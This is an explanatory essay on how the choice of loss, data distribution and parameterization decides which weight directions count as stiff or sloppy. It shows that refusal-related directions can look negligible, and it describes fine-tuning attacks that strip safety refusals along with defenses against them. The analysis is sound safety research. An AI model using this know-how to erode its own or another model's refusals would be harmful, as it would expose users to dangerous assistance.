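# Why stiff and sloppy classifications depend on the loss, the data distribution and the parameterization

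## What stiff and sloppy mean, and the three choices behind the labels

Stiff and sloppy describe directions in a model's parameter space. A neural network contains adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a large language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) has billions of them. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one axis per parameter, so changing the weights is a step through that space. A direction is stiff if a small step along it makes the model's predictions noticeably worse, and sloppy if a step of the same size barely affects them.

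"Worse" is usually measured by a loss, a single number that falls as predictions improve. For a language model, the loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that came next, averaged over a large body of text.

The labels are useful for shrinking a network, where engineers look for weights they can delete without raising the loss. Pruning methods have relied on estimates of curvature since at least 1990, as Granziol and Juarev recount in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026). But developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and such requests may make up a very small share of the text over which the loss is averaged. A weight that matters only for refusal could then look safe to delete.

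### From a weight change to a loss change

Write $\theta$ for the list of current parameter values and $d$ for a small change to it. A second-order expansion approximates the new loss as

$$L(\theta+d) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss in each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope in parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the predicted change in loss is $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$. Real networks need not be at a minimum, so dropping the gradient term is an idealization. The Hessian of a training loss can even have negative curvature in some directions, as Martens notes in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014).

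An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $v$ that multiplication by $H$ only stretches or shrinks, $Hv=\lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A step of length $t$ along an eigenvector changes the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$. The energy in a stretched spring has the same formula, and in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) compare each eigenvalue to the stiffness of a spring that holds one combination of parameters near its best value. In any other direction, the curvature is $v^\top H v$ for a step $v$ of unit length, which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues.

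A direction is stiff if a given loss has high curvature along it, and sloppy if that loss has low curvature along it. The loss grows with the square of the step, so the distance needed to raise it by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. If two eigenvalues differ by a factor of a million, a step along the sloppy direction must be a thousand times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

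The expansion holds only for small steps, and this limit matters most in sloppy directions. There the quadratic term is tiny, so cubic and higher terms determine how far the parameters can move. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) make this point in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*. In their model of a cell-signaling network, the quadratic approximation badly overestimated the uncertainty of one prediction. They add that it can also underestimate uncertainty.

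Size is another obstacle, because a model with seven billion parameters has a Hessian with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, which nobody can store. Researchers instead compute the product of $H$ with one direction $v$ at a time. They take the gradient at two points, one slightly forward along $v$ and one slightly back, and divide the difference by the distance between the points. Granziol and Juarev did this for open language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They also tested a common shortcut, which keeps the curvature within blocks of parameters and sets the curvature between blocks to zero. Its errors could be as large as the quantity it was meant to approximate. A reported curvature may therefore describe a simplified $H$, so it is worth checking which version was used.

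### The Fisher matrix

The Hessian of a loss compares predictions with data. One can also leave the data's answers out and ask how far the predictions themselves move when the weights change. The standard measure of that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

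It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take $P$ to be the model's output distribution after a change $d$ and $Q$ the distribution before it. The divergence is at its minimum when $d$ is zero, so it has no first-order term, and Martens gives the leading term, averaged over inputs, as $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(y|x)}\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\right].$$

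For each input $x$, we sample an output $y$ from the model itself, compute the gradient of that output's log-probability, and multiply the gradient by its transpose. The average of these products is the Fisher information matrix.

Suppose a one-parameter model refuses a request with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and complies otherwise. Its Fisher matrix is the single number $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at $\theta=0$, where the model refuses half the time. Increasing $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the refusal rate to about 52.5%. The formula gives a divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.25\times0.01=0.00125$, and the exact value is about 0.001248.

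When the loss is a negative log-probability, the Fisher matrix $F$ and the Hessian $H$ are averages of the same second derivatives, as Martens shows. $F$ averages them over outputs sampled from the model, and $H$ over the outputs recorded in the data. The two matrices are equal when the model's predicted distribution matches the true one, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, a 2016 survey, describes $F$ as approaching $H$ in that limit. Bauer and colleagues rely on this equality for an image classifier that fits its training data perfectly. No language model predicts human text that well, so for language models $F$ only approximates $H$. Researchers use several variants of $F$, which differ in where the outputs come from.

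### Decaying exponentials and the origin of the words

The terms "stiff" and "sloppy" come from physicists who fitted large models to biological data. Gutenkunst and colleagues credit the idea of sloppiness to a 2003 paper by Kevin Brown and James Sethna. Brown and coworkers built a model of growth-factor signaling in rat cells, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. After the fit, the plausible range of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

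This turned out to be common. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 published models of systems such as cell cycles, circadian rhythms and metabolism. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest.

A sum of decaying exponentials shows where such a spread comes from. Imagine a sample that contains equal amounts of several radioactive isotopes and a detector that records only the total radiation. The signal is $\sum_i e^{-\gamma_i t}$, with one decay rate $\gamma_i$ per isotope. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, take the logarithms of the rates as parameters and the squared error of the total signal, summed evenly over the logarithm of time, as the loss. At the true rates the Hessian has the entries

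$$H_{ij}=\frac{2\gamma_i\gamma_j}{(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)^2} .$$

For two isotopes with rates 1 and 1.1, the diagonal entries are 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries are about 0.4989. The eigenvalues are the sum and difference of these values, roughly 0.999 and 0.0011. Both rates rise together in the stiff direction, while in the sloppy direction one rises and the other falls by the same proportion, which barely changes the total. Raising both rates by 1% increases the loss by about $10^{-4}$, while raising one and lowering the other by 1% increases it by about $10^{-7}$.

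Each rate has a curvature of 0.5 on its own, so only a combination of the two is sloppy. The effect becomes extreme with more isotopes. For twelve common radionuclides with half-lives under 100 days, Waterfall and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue was ten billion times smaller than the largest. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes the correct model and a complete record of the signal.

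How much the sloppy combination matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone forecasting the total radiation can ignore it, but someone identifying the isotopes in the sample needs it, because the difference between the two rates is what would tell them apart.

Models with many parameters need not be sloppy. For example, when one fits a plane to a cloud of points, the eigenvalues are all roughly the same size.

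### Where sloppy begins

The definitions above set no threshold between stiff and sloppy. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual spectrum, in which each combination of parameters matters less than the one before it by a roughly constant factor, so there is no clear boundary between the two.

Papers that use a cutoff for sloppiness choose different ones. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) counts a model as sloppy when its smallest eigenvalue is about a thousandth of its largest, or less. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) calls a model sloppy only if its eigenvalues span at least six powers of ten, and non-sloppy if they span three or fewer. A model whose largest eigenvalue is exactly a thousand times its smallest is therefore sloppy by the first rule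 and non-sloppy by the second.

The Hessians of neural networks typically have many eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers well above them. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces this pattern to nearby configurations with hidden symmetries. In classifiers, the number of outliers tends to match the number of classes. In ResNet20, a ten-class image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, Bauer and colleagues found a handful of stiff directions followed by a long tail of ever smaller eigenvalues with no visible lower limit. So there may be a gap at the top of the spectrum, but the tail has no clear cutoff below which directions stop mattering.

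The evidence from language models is more limited but consistent with this. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computes the full Hessian of a very small GPT-style model on a toy text task and finds a largest eigenvalue of about 217, with most others near zero. For Llama 2-7B, a model of realistic size, *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the eigenvalues fall off within a power-law envelope. That spectrum is partial because it covers only the singular values of the weight matrices (the stretching factors of each matrix) and ignores curvature between layers.

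### A model with two parameters

A much smaller model is enough to show what can go wrong with the labels. Let it have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, with training complete at $a=b=0$. Common inputs use only $a$, and their loss is $\tfrac12a^2$. Harmful requests use only $b$, and their loss, which is low when the model refuses, is $\tfrac12(100)b^2$. If harmful requests make up a share $p$ of all inputs, the average loss is

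$$L(a,b)=(1-p)\,\tfrac12a^2+p\,\tfrac12(100)\,b^2,\qquad p=0.00001 .$$

For this example, we assume that $p$ is one request in a hundred thousand. The second derivative is $1-p\approx 1$ along $a$ and $100p=0.001$ along $b$. The mixed derivative is zero, so the two axes are the eigenvectors. The curvature along $b$ is about a thousandth of that along $a$, so in the usual terminology $a$ is stiff and $b$ is sloppy.

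Now move each parameter by 0.3.

| Step | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on common inputs | Rise in loss on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ by 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| $b$ by 0.3 | 0.000045 | 0 | 4.5 |

If the loss on a harmful request is the negative log-probability of refusing, a rise of 4.5 lowers that probability from nearly 100% to about 1%. The model now rarely refuses such requests, but the average loss has changed only in the fifth decimal place. This makes $b$ a behaviorally critical direction, meaning that a small weight change of stated size along it alters a behavior of interest, whatever happens to the average loss. It is also correctly classified as a sloppy direction of $L$. The two descriptions are compatible because the first concerns a particular behavior and the second concerns the average loss.

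A sloppy combination of parameters can still matter for behavior that the loss doesn't measure. Transtrum and colleagues call sloppy combinations unimportant, which is fair for their purpose of predicting the behavior that the loss measures. They note that a model's predictions are well constrained as long as they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. Refusal in the example doesn't meet this condition, since it depends only on $b$. Bauer and colleagues give a related warning from biology, where a gene network in the fruit fly can have many sloppy directions even though no single gene can be knocked out without changing performance. This is because the sloppy directions are mixtures that don't line up with individual genes.

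The label on $b$ depends on three choices: the loss to differentiate, the distribution of inputs to average it over, and the coordinates for the weights. In some cases from biology, the loss and the inputs each affect whether a parameter is labeled stiff or sloppy.

Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, discuss a gene network that produces a striped pattern in the fruit fly embryo. A few parameter directions are stiff when the loss measures the full time course of every component, but the network can tolerate large changes along some of them when the loss measures only whether the final pattern is correct. The paper also discusses a bacterial clock protein at several temperatures, which serve as the inputs. The region of acceptable parameters rotates as the temperature changes, and a fit to all the temperatures at once has roughly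 one more stiff direction than a fit to a single temperature.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that deep networks are sloppy because of the task they learn, which is a further reason to look at the inputs. A flexible enough network can fit even random labels, so limited capacity can't explain the sloppiness. Real images, text and sound vary strongly along a few directions and very little along most others, and the network's spectrum reflects this.

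As for the coordinates, merely restating a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes the eigenvalues and leaves every prediction as it was.

In the two-parameter example, all three choices are explicit, so we can vary them one at a time to see which made $b$ sloppy and whether it would still be sloppy under different choices. This is harder for a real language model, because nobody knows in advance which direction corresponds to $b$.

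## How the choice of loss changes which directions look stiff

In the two-parameter example, the loss on harmful requests was a parabola, which kept the arithmetic simple. The usual loss for language models, the negative log-probability, is also called cross-entropy, and its graph has a different shape. To see what difference that makes, suppose the model refuses a harmful request with probability

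$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=10-50b .$$

The margin $m$ measures how strongly the model favors refusing over complying. It falls from 10 at $b=0$, where the model refuses 99.995% of the time, to zero at $b=0.2$, where it refuses half the time.

We can now keep the inputs and the coordinates fixed and vary only the loss.

| Loss on a harmful request | Curvature along $b$ at $b=0$ |
|---|---|
| Squared change in margin, $\tfrac12(m-10)^2$ | 2,500 |
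| Cross-entropy, $-\log q$ | 0.11 |
| Squared error in probability, $\tfrac12(1-q)^2$ | 0.00001 |

Suppose we add each of these losses separately, with equal weight, to the loss on common inputs, which has a curvature of 1 along $a$. Then $b$ is far stiffer than $a$ with the first loss and sloppier than $a$ with the other two. The model and the distance to the coin flip are the same in every row.

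### Output sensitivity and residual errors

A loss is a composition of two functions. The network turns weights into outputs $f$, and the loss function turns those outputs into a single number. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian for one input into two parts:

$$H=J^\top A\,J+\sum_k r_k\,\nabla^2 f_k .$$

$J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, which measure how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. $A$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The numbers $r_k$ are the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. They act as residuals, and for squared error they equal the prediction minus the target.

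The first part of the Hessian, the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, is large in directions that change the outputs. The second part involves the curvature of the network and shrinks with the residuals. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference between the Hessian and the first part in terms of the residuals. This difference is zero when the model fits the data perfectly.

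The choice of loss enters through $A$ and $r$. With the margin as the output, its derivative along $b$ is $-50$, and the square of this contributes a factor of 2,500 under any loss. Squared error in the margin has $A=1$ everywhere, while cross-entropy has $A=q(1-q)$, which is about 0.000045 for a refusal this confident. This difference in $A$ accounts for the whole difference between the first two rows of the table.

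The Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the first part of the Hessian, can leave out a large fraction of the curvature even when the absolute gap between the two is small. In the last row of the table, if the output is the probability $q$, each part of the Hessian contributes about 0.000005. The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore leaves out half the curvature, even though the model is 99.995% right.

The split also depends on what one counts as an output. Kunstner and colleagues give an extreme case in which the weights are the "outputs" and the first part equals the entire Hessian. The usual choice is the logits, the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. The first part is then the Fisher matrix if the loss is cross-entropy or squared error. In our example the margin is linear in $b$, so the second part is zero, and the Hessian and the Fisher matrix of the cross-entropy are both 0.11.

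### Saturation

With a curvature of 0.1135, the quadratic estimate for a move of 0.2 is $\tfrac12\times0.1135\times0.04\approx0.0023$ nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The true loss after that move is 0.69 nats.

| $b$ | Refusal probability | True loss | Quadratic estimate | Curvature at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0006 | 16.6 |
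| 0.2 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.0023 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 5.0 | 0.0051 | 16.6 |

The estimate is about 300 times too small at the coin flip, and including the slope at $b=0$ would add only 0.0005 to it. The estimate fails because cross-entropy saturates. Once the model is nearly certain of the right answer, the loss is close to zero and almost flat, and it stays that way until the margin is nearly zero. At $b=0.3$ the loss is close to the 4.5 that the parabola gave, but its curvature at the starting point is nearly 900 times lower than the parabola's.

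So a confident behavior can look sloppy even when a small parameter change could make it fail. We averaged only over harmful requests, so no common inputs could have hidden the effect. Whether alignment training flattens the safety Fisher (a Fisher matrix computed only on safety data) in this way is an empirical question.

Larger weights make the problem worse. Doubling both numbers in the margin, so that $m=20-100b$, makes the model more confident at $b=0$ and lowers the curvature there from 0.11 to about 0.00002, but the predicted probability still falls to 50% at $b=0.2$.

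*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) makes a general version of this argument. For feed-forward networks trained with cross-entropy, the Hessian behaves like a polynomial in the weights multiplied by an exponential that shrinks as the correct answer's score rises above the others. As training drives the loss towards zero, the exponential shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the curvature falls. A penalty on large weights should therefore raise the curvature, and it did in Granziol's experiments. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, increasing the penalty raised the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. In a 164-layer image classifier, the penalty raised the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) from 0.00005 to 0.003. Both versions of that classifier fitted at least 99.89% of their training images, but the penalized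 version, which had the sharper loss, was more accurate on new images (77.4% against 73.1%).

Granziol argues against the belief that flat minima generalize better, and the experiments don't measure how far a behavior is from failing. The sixtyfold difference in the large network may not be due only to confidence, because shrinking the weights of a network with normalization layers can also raise its curvature. The effect is much smaller in the logistic regression, which has no such layers, but the effect has the same direction in both models, and that direction matches the algebra.

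A quadratic estimate can fail for reasons other than saturation. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) tests the estimate on five language models after quantization (rounding the weights to lower precision) and reports failures of the diagonal version, which ignores interactions between weights. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the rounding errors in two input channels of one weight matrix lined up with the gradient, and none of the weight statistics computed in the paper revealed this. The estimate failed for a different reason in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny weight change can switch a token to another sub-network, so the output jumps and no smooth expansion describes it.

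### The empirical Fisher

The empirical Fisher averages squared gradients as the Fisher matrix does, but over answers recorded in a dataset instead of answers sampled from the model. (Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers simply call the Fisher, as Kunstner and colleagues warn, so the name alone doesn't settle which matrix a paper means.)

For a confident refusal, the two differ by a factor of about 22,000. If the recorded answer is a refusal, the gradient along $b$ is $50(1-q)\approx0.0023$, and its square is about 0.000005, compared with a Fisher value of 0.11. Almost all of the Fisher value comes from the compliant answer, which a dataset of refusals never contains. The model complies with probability 0.000045, but the gradient for complying is about 50 in size, so this answer contributes $0.000045\times2500\approx0.11$.

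Sampling labels from the model is unbiased and, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, takes no more computation than using the recorded labels. But it helps little here, because the chance of drawing even one compliance in 500 samples is about 2%, and without one the estimate is as small as the empirical Fisher. With only two possible answers, it is easy to compute the gradient for each and weight them by probability. A language model with a large vocabulary and long responses has too many possible responses to enumerate.

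Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher only when the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data relative to its size. People often defend the empirical Fisher on the grounds that the model fits well, but high accuracy doesn't show that these conditions hold. In their logistic regressions, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation only for the correctly specified model, which was 73% accurate, while the misspecified models were at least 85% accurate. The empirical Fisher fails for a different reason when a network fits every training example almost perfectly, because the individual gradients go to zero and so does the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally doesn't.

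*Affect and Effect* (2026) finds that, in a classifier that predicts emotions from brain-wave recordings, the empirical Fisher comes close to the true Fisher with about 500 samples. It also reports that the true Fisher can approximate the Hessian poorly when noise and a misspecified model prevent good convergence.

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), a method for training a network on new tasks without forgetting old ones, is a practical test of these estimates. It scores each weight's importance using the diagonal of a Fisher matrix computed on the old data, then penalizes changes to the important weights. A weight wrongly classified as sloppy gets little protection, so training on a new task can change it and make the network forget the old one.

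van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, ran EWC with several versions of the matrix. The harder of two tests split a ten-class image dataset into five tasks. Average accuracy at the end was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.8% with sampled labels and 83.3% with the empirical Fisher. A cruder shortcut that adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring them, so that opposite gradients cancel, reached 83.4%. Without EWC, accuracy was 69.5%. On an easier test with handwritten digits, the best results were about equal, but the crude shortcut needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact Fisher did.

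These differences are small compared with a factor of 22,000. One likely reason is that tuning the penalty strength corrects the overall scale of the matrix but not the ranking of weights that serve behaviors of unequal confidence. If two behaviors are equally sensitive to their weights, but one has a probability of 90% and the other 99.995%, the Fisher gives the first about 2,000 times more curvature, and the empirical Fisher gives it about five million times more. If refusal is the more confident behavior, its weights rank near the bottom.

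Much larger losses appear when the network must tell all the old and new classes apart. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that each importance score in the final layer contains the factor $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a class and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. When the model is confident and right, this factor vanishes for every class. They reverse the sign of the logits when computing the scores, so a confident correct prediction produces a large gradient. In our example this would raise the score for $b$ from 0.000005 to about 2,500. In one of their tests on a 100-class image dataset, final accuracy rose from 5.8% to 58.9%. Some of that gain may have another cause, since they built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the software libraries that van de Ven says use the crude shortcut.

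Avoiding saturation has its own drawback. Liu and Chang also examine a method that scores weights by their effect on the size of the logits, without converting the logits to probabilities. It gives high importance to weights behind a large negative logit, even though changing that logit barely affects any prediction. Squared change in margin has the same drawback in our example, because it gives the same loss for doubling the margin from 10 to 20 as for reducing it to zero.

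Some engineers instead compute the Fisher matrix before training converges. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect when the Fisher was computed after convergence. The researchers therefore computed the Fisher at the tenth pass through the data, while gradients were still sizable. The resulting scores describe a model that was still learning, so they may rank the weights differently from scores computed after convergence.

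The issue also arises in safety research. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines the curvature of refusal with a Fisher matrix and estimates it with an empirical proxy, using harmful prompts paired with refusals. If a model refuses those prompts almost every time, the proxy may be tiny for the directions that matter most. The same caution would apply to any empirical estimate of the high-curvature "alignment subspace" that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines using the Fisher matrix.

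### When the slope matters more than the curvature

At a minimum of one loss, a second loss can still have a nonzero gradient, so its second-order expansion keeps the gradient term. Halving the step halves this term but quarters the curvature term, so the gradient term dominates for small enough steps in any direction where the slope is nonzero.

Suppose the average loss in the original two-parameter example is at a minimum, and a customer fine-tunes the model on a new loss $M=\tfrac12(b-0.5)^2$. At $b=0$, $M$ has a slope of $-0.5$ and a curvature of 1. Increasing $b$ by 0.01 lowers $M$ by 0.005 through the slope and raises it by 0.00005 through the curvature. The same step raises the average loss by only 0.00000005, so the average loss barely penalizes a change that the new loss strongly favors. The curvature of the average loss correctly describes this small penalty, but it doesn't include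 the gradient of $M$ that drives the change.

The slope of a single loss can also become nonzero again once someone changes the weights. Many quantization methods drop the first-order term because a trained model should be near a minimum. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) argues that accumulated rounding errors move the model away from that minimum, and finds that the dropped term is not negligible in the language model Llama3-8B. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) measures the gradient that remains after a second-order correction. The step implied by this gradient is larger than the second-order correction in every layer, and more than ten times larger in most layers. Neither result concerns refusal.

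Using only the slope causes the opposite mistake. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes weights to study why models agree too readily with users, notes that two weights with small individual scores can have a large joint effect. This would happen in a network with a backup for some function, where removing either part does little but removing both destroys the function. A first-order ranking misses the joint effect because it omits the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian.

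Curvature also doesn't show whether a step makes behavior better or worse, because the quadratic term is the same for a step $d$ and its reverse $-d$. In the saturation example, moving $b$ by $+0.2$ reduces the probability of refusal to 50%, while moving it by $-0.2$ raises the margin to 20 and makes refusal almost certain. The quadratic estimate is 0.0023 for both.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* avoids the slope by measuring deviation from the aligned model's refusal behavior. By construction, this loss has its minimum, zero, at the aligned weights. But to second order, it changes by the same amount for equal moves towards more or less refusal. The sign of the margin's derivative, $-50$, distinguishes the two, and the derivative doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident.

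### Averaging over tokens

So far we have treated a refusal as a single choice. But a language model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Researchers can use this sum as the loss, or divide it by the number of tokens to get a per-token average. Which one they use matters if refusal depends on only a few tokens.

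In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response to 96.1% of their harmful test prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The underlying base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot".

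One refusal they quote, to a question about breaking into a house, is 325 tokens long. Suppose that $b$ affects only the first token. Averaging the loss over all 325 tokens then lowers the curvature along $b$ from 0.11 to 0.00035, and the loss at a probability of 50% from 0.69 to 0.002. Even if the choice were spread over five tokens, they would be only 1.5% of the tokens averaged.

The remaining tokens may provide little further evidence about refusal. When we compute the loss on a recorded refusal, the model predicts each token from the earlier ones, so by the middle of the response its input already includes "I cannot". The result for the base model suggests that a model needs hardly any safety training to continue such a text, so a model that would no longer begin a refusal might still predict the rest of one well. The later tokens also contribute curvature, but much of it concerns the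 wording of the refusal.

Fine-tuning attacks also have their largest effects on the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. In six gradient steps, the share of harmful test prompts it answered (the attack success rate) rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The loss and its gradient were initially much larger on the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there.

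They then changed the fine-tuning loss to protect those positions. The new loss compares each training token's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. Once fine-tuning has raised that probability far enough, the token's gradient shrinks and the model stops learning from it. Each position has its own constant that controls how quickly this happens, and they made the restraint strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on a harmless summarization dataset, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, with only a small drop in summary quality. The experiment shows how much the weighting of tokens can matter when the data and the starting model stay the same, though it didn't measure curvature.

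Later work complicates the idea that refusal is only a few tokens deep. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On the paper's measure, suppression of unsafe text between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. Shallow refusal therefore depends partly on the training method, and a weighting that suits one model may not suit another.

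*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds a safety signal deep inside responses even without new training. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at those tokens made harmful and harmless answers easy to separate, increasingly so further into the response, while ordinary response tokens gave a much weaker signal. Ordinary responses don't contain the inserted tokens, so a loss computed on them could assign low curvature to weights that produce this signal, regardless of how much each token counts in the loss.

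## Why averaging over data hides rare inputs

Averaging a loss over the tokens of an answer reduces the curvature due to a decision expressed in only one token. Averaging over inputs likewise reduces the curvature due to a behavior needed for only a few inputs, and this reduction can be far greater.

Suppose the inputs fall into groups, and group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of them. The average loss is $L=\sum_k\pi_kL_k$, where $L_k$ is the average loss within the group. The shares are constants, so differentiating twice gives the mixture rule:

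$$H=\sum_k\pi_kH_k,\qquad v^\top Hv=\sum_k\pi_k\,v^\top H_kv .$$

The curvature of the average loss along any direction $v$ is the sum of the curvatures of the loss on each input, weighted by how often that input occurs. This holds exactly for any values of the model weights, whether or not training has reached a minimum. It also holds for the Fisher matrix, because that is an average over inputs too.

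In the two-parameter example, the loss on common inputs has a curvature of 1 along $a$, and the loss on harmful requests has a curvature of 100 along $b$. We can keep both curvatures fixed and change only the proportion of harmful requests in the data.

| Share of harmful requests | Curvature along $a$ | Curvature along $b$ | Stiffer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 0.001 | $a$ |
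| about 1% (1 in 101) | 0.99 | 0.99 | neither |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | $b$ |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | $b$ |

Every row uses the same model, but when we compute stiffness only on harmful requests, $b$ is stiff and $a$ is maximally sloppy.

At the original share of one in a hundred thousand, moving $b$ by 0.2 adds $\tfrac12\times100\times0.04=2$ nats to the loss on a harmful request but 0.00002 nats to the average loss. For $b$ to look as stiff as $a$, the loss on harmful requests would need a curvature of about 100,000 along $b$.

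The effects of dilution and saturation also multiply. With the cross-entropy loss from the previous section, the curvature on a confident refusal was 0.11 instead of 100, so the average curvature along $b$ would be about 0.000001.

If a weight change raises the average loss by $\varepsilon$ without lowering any group's loss, then the loss of group $k$ rises by at most $\varepsilon/\pi_k$. In the example, this bound guarantees that the loss on harmful requests rises by less than 0.1 nats only if the average loss rises by less than 0.000001 nats. An engineer comparing two versions of a model on a test set would struggle to detect a difference that small.

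### Rare inputs in a finite sample

Nobody can average over every possible input, so researchers estimate curvature from a sample. The chance that 10,000 randomly drawn inputs include no harmful request is

$$(1-0.00001)^{10{,}000}\approx0.905 .$$

The estimated curvature along $b$ is therefore exactly zero in about 90% of such samples, and $b$ looks like a parameter that the model never uses. About 9% of samples contain one harmful request, which gives an estimate of $100/10{,}000=0.01$, ten times the true value. The estimator is unbiased, but no sample of this size can give the true value.

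A sample needs about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including even one harmful request. The relative error of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{np}$ for $n$ inputs, so reducing it to 10% takes about ten million inputs. These figures assume that all harmful requests have the same curvature. Real requests differ, which would raise the figures further.

Collecting harmful requests separately, computing their curvature and multiplying it by $p$ avoids the sampling noise. The result, 0.001, is accurate but still a thousand times smaller than the curvature along $a$, because multiplying by $p$ dilutes the contribution of harmful requests.

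### Linear regression and the covariance of the inputs

In linear regression, the data determine the curvature completely. The model predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over inputs. Its Hessian is

$$H=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top],$$

which is the covariance matrix of the inputs if each feature has mean zero. The targets don't appear in it, and neither do the current weights. Along a unit direction $v$, the curvature is the average of $(v^\top x)^2$, so a direction is sloppy exactly when the inputs barely vary along it.

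The two-parameter example is a linear regression in which a common input is $x=(1,0)$, a harmful request is $x=(0,10)$, and $a$ and $b$ are measured from their best values. The curvature along $b$ is the share of harmful requests times the squared size of their feature, $0.00001\times10^2=0.001$. A rare input can therefore make a direction stiff if its feature is large enough, but here the feature would have to be about 316 instead of 10 to make $b$ as stiff as $a$.

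Mao and colleagues trace the sloppiness of deep networks to the task and build their argument on the linear case, although deep networks are not linear. They computed the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix for the pixels of small photographs, for embeddings of 16-token stretches of text and for spectrograms of one-second bird recordings. In all three, the eigenvalues were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the sloppy models from biology.

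The same eigenvalues control how fast a linear model learns. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\alpha\lambda$. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so the parts with tiny eigenvalues hardly change during training.

Mao and colleagues argue that linear models are informative about deep ones by comparing their predictions throughout training. Network architectures with 0.6 million to 50 million weights all stayed close to a region of prediction space that 50 dimensions could describe almost completely. Linear models trained on the same images covered a similar region, though they never fitted the data perfectly.

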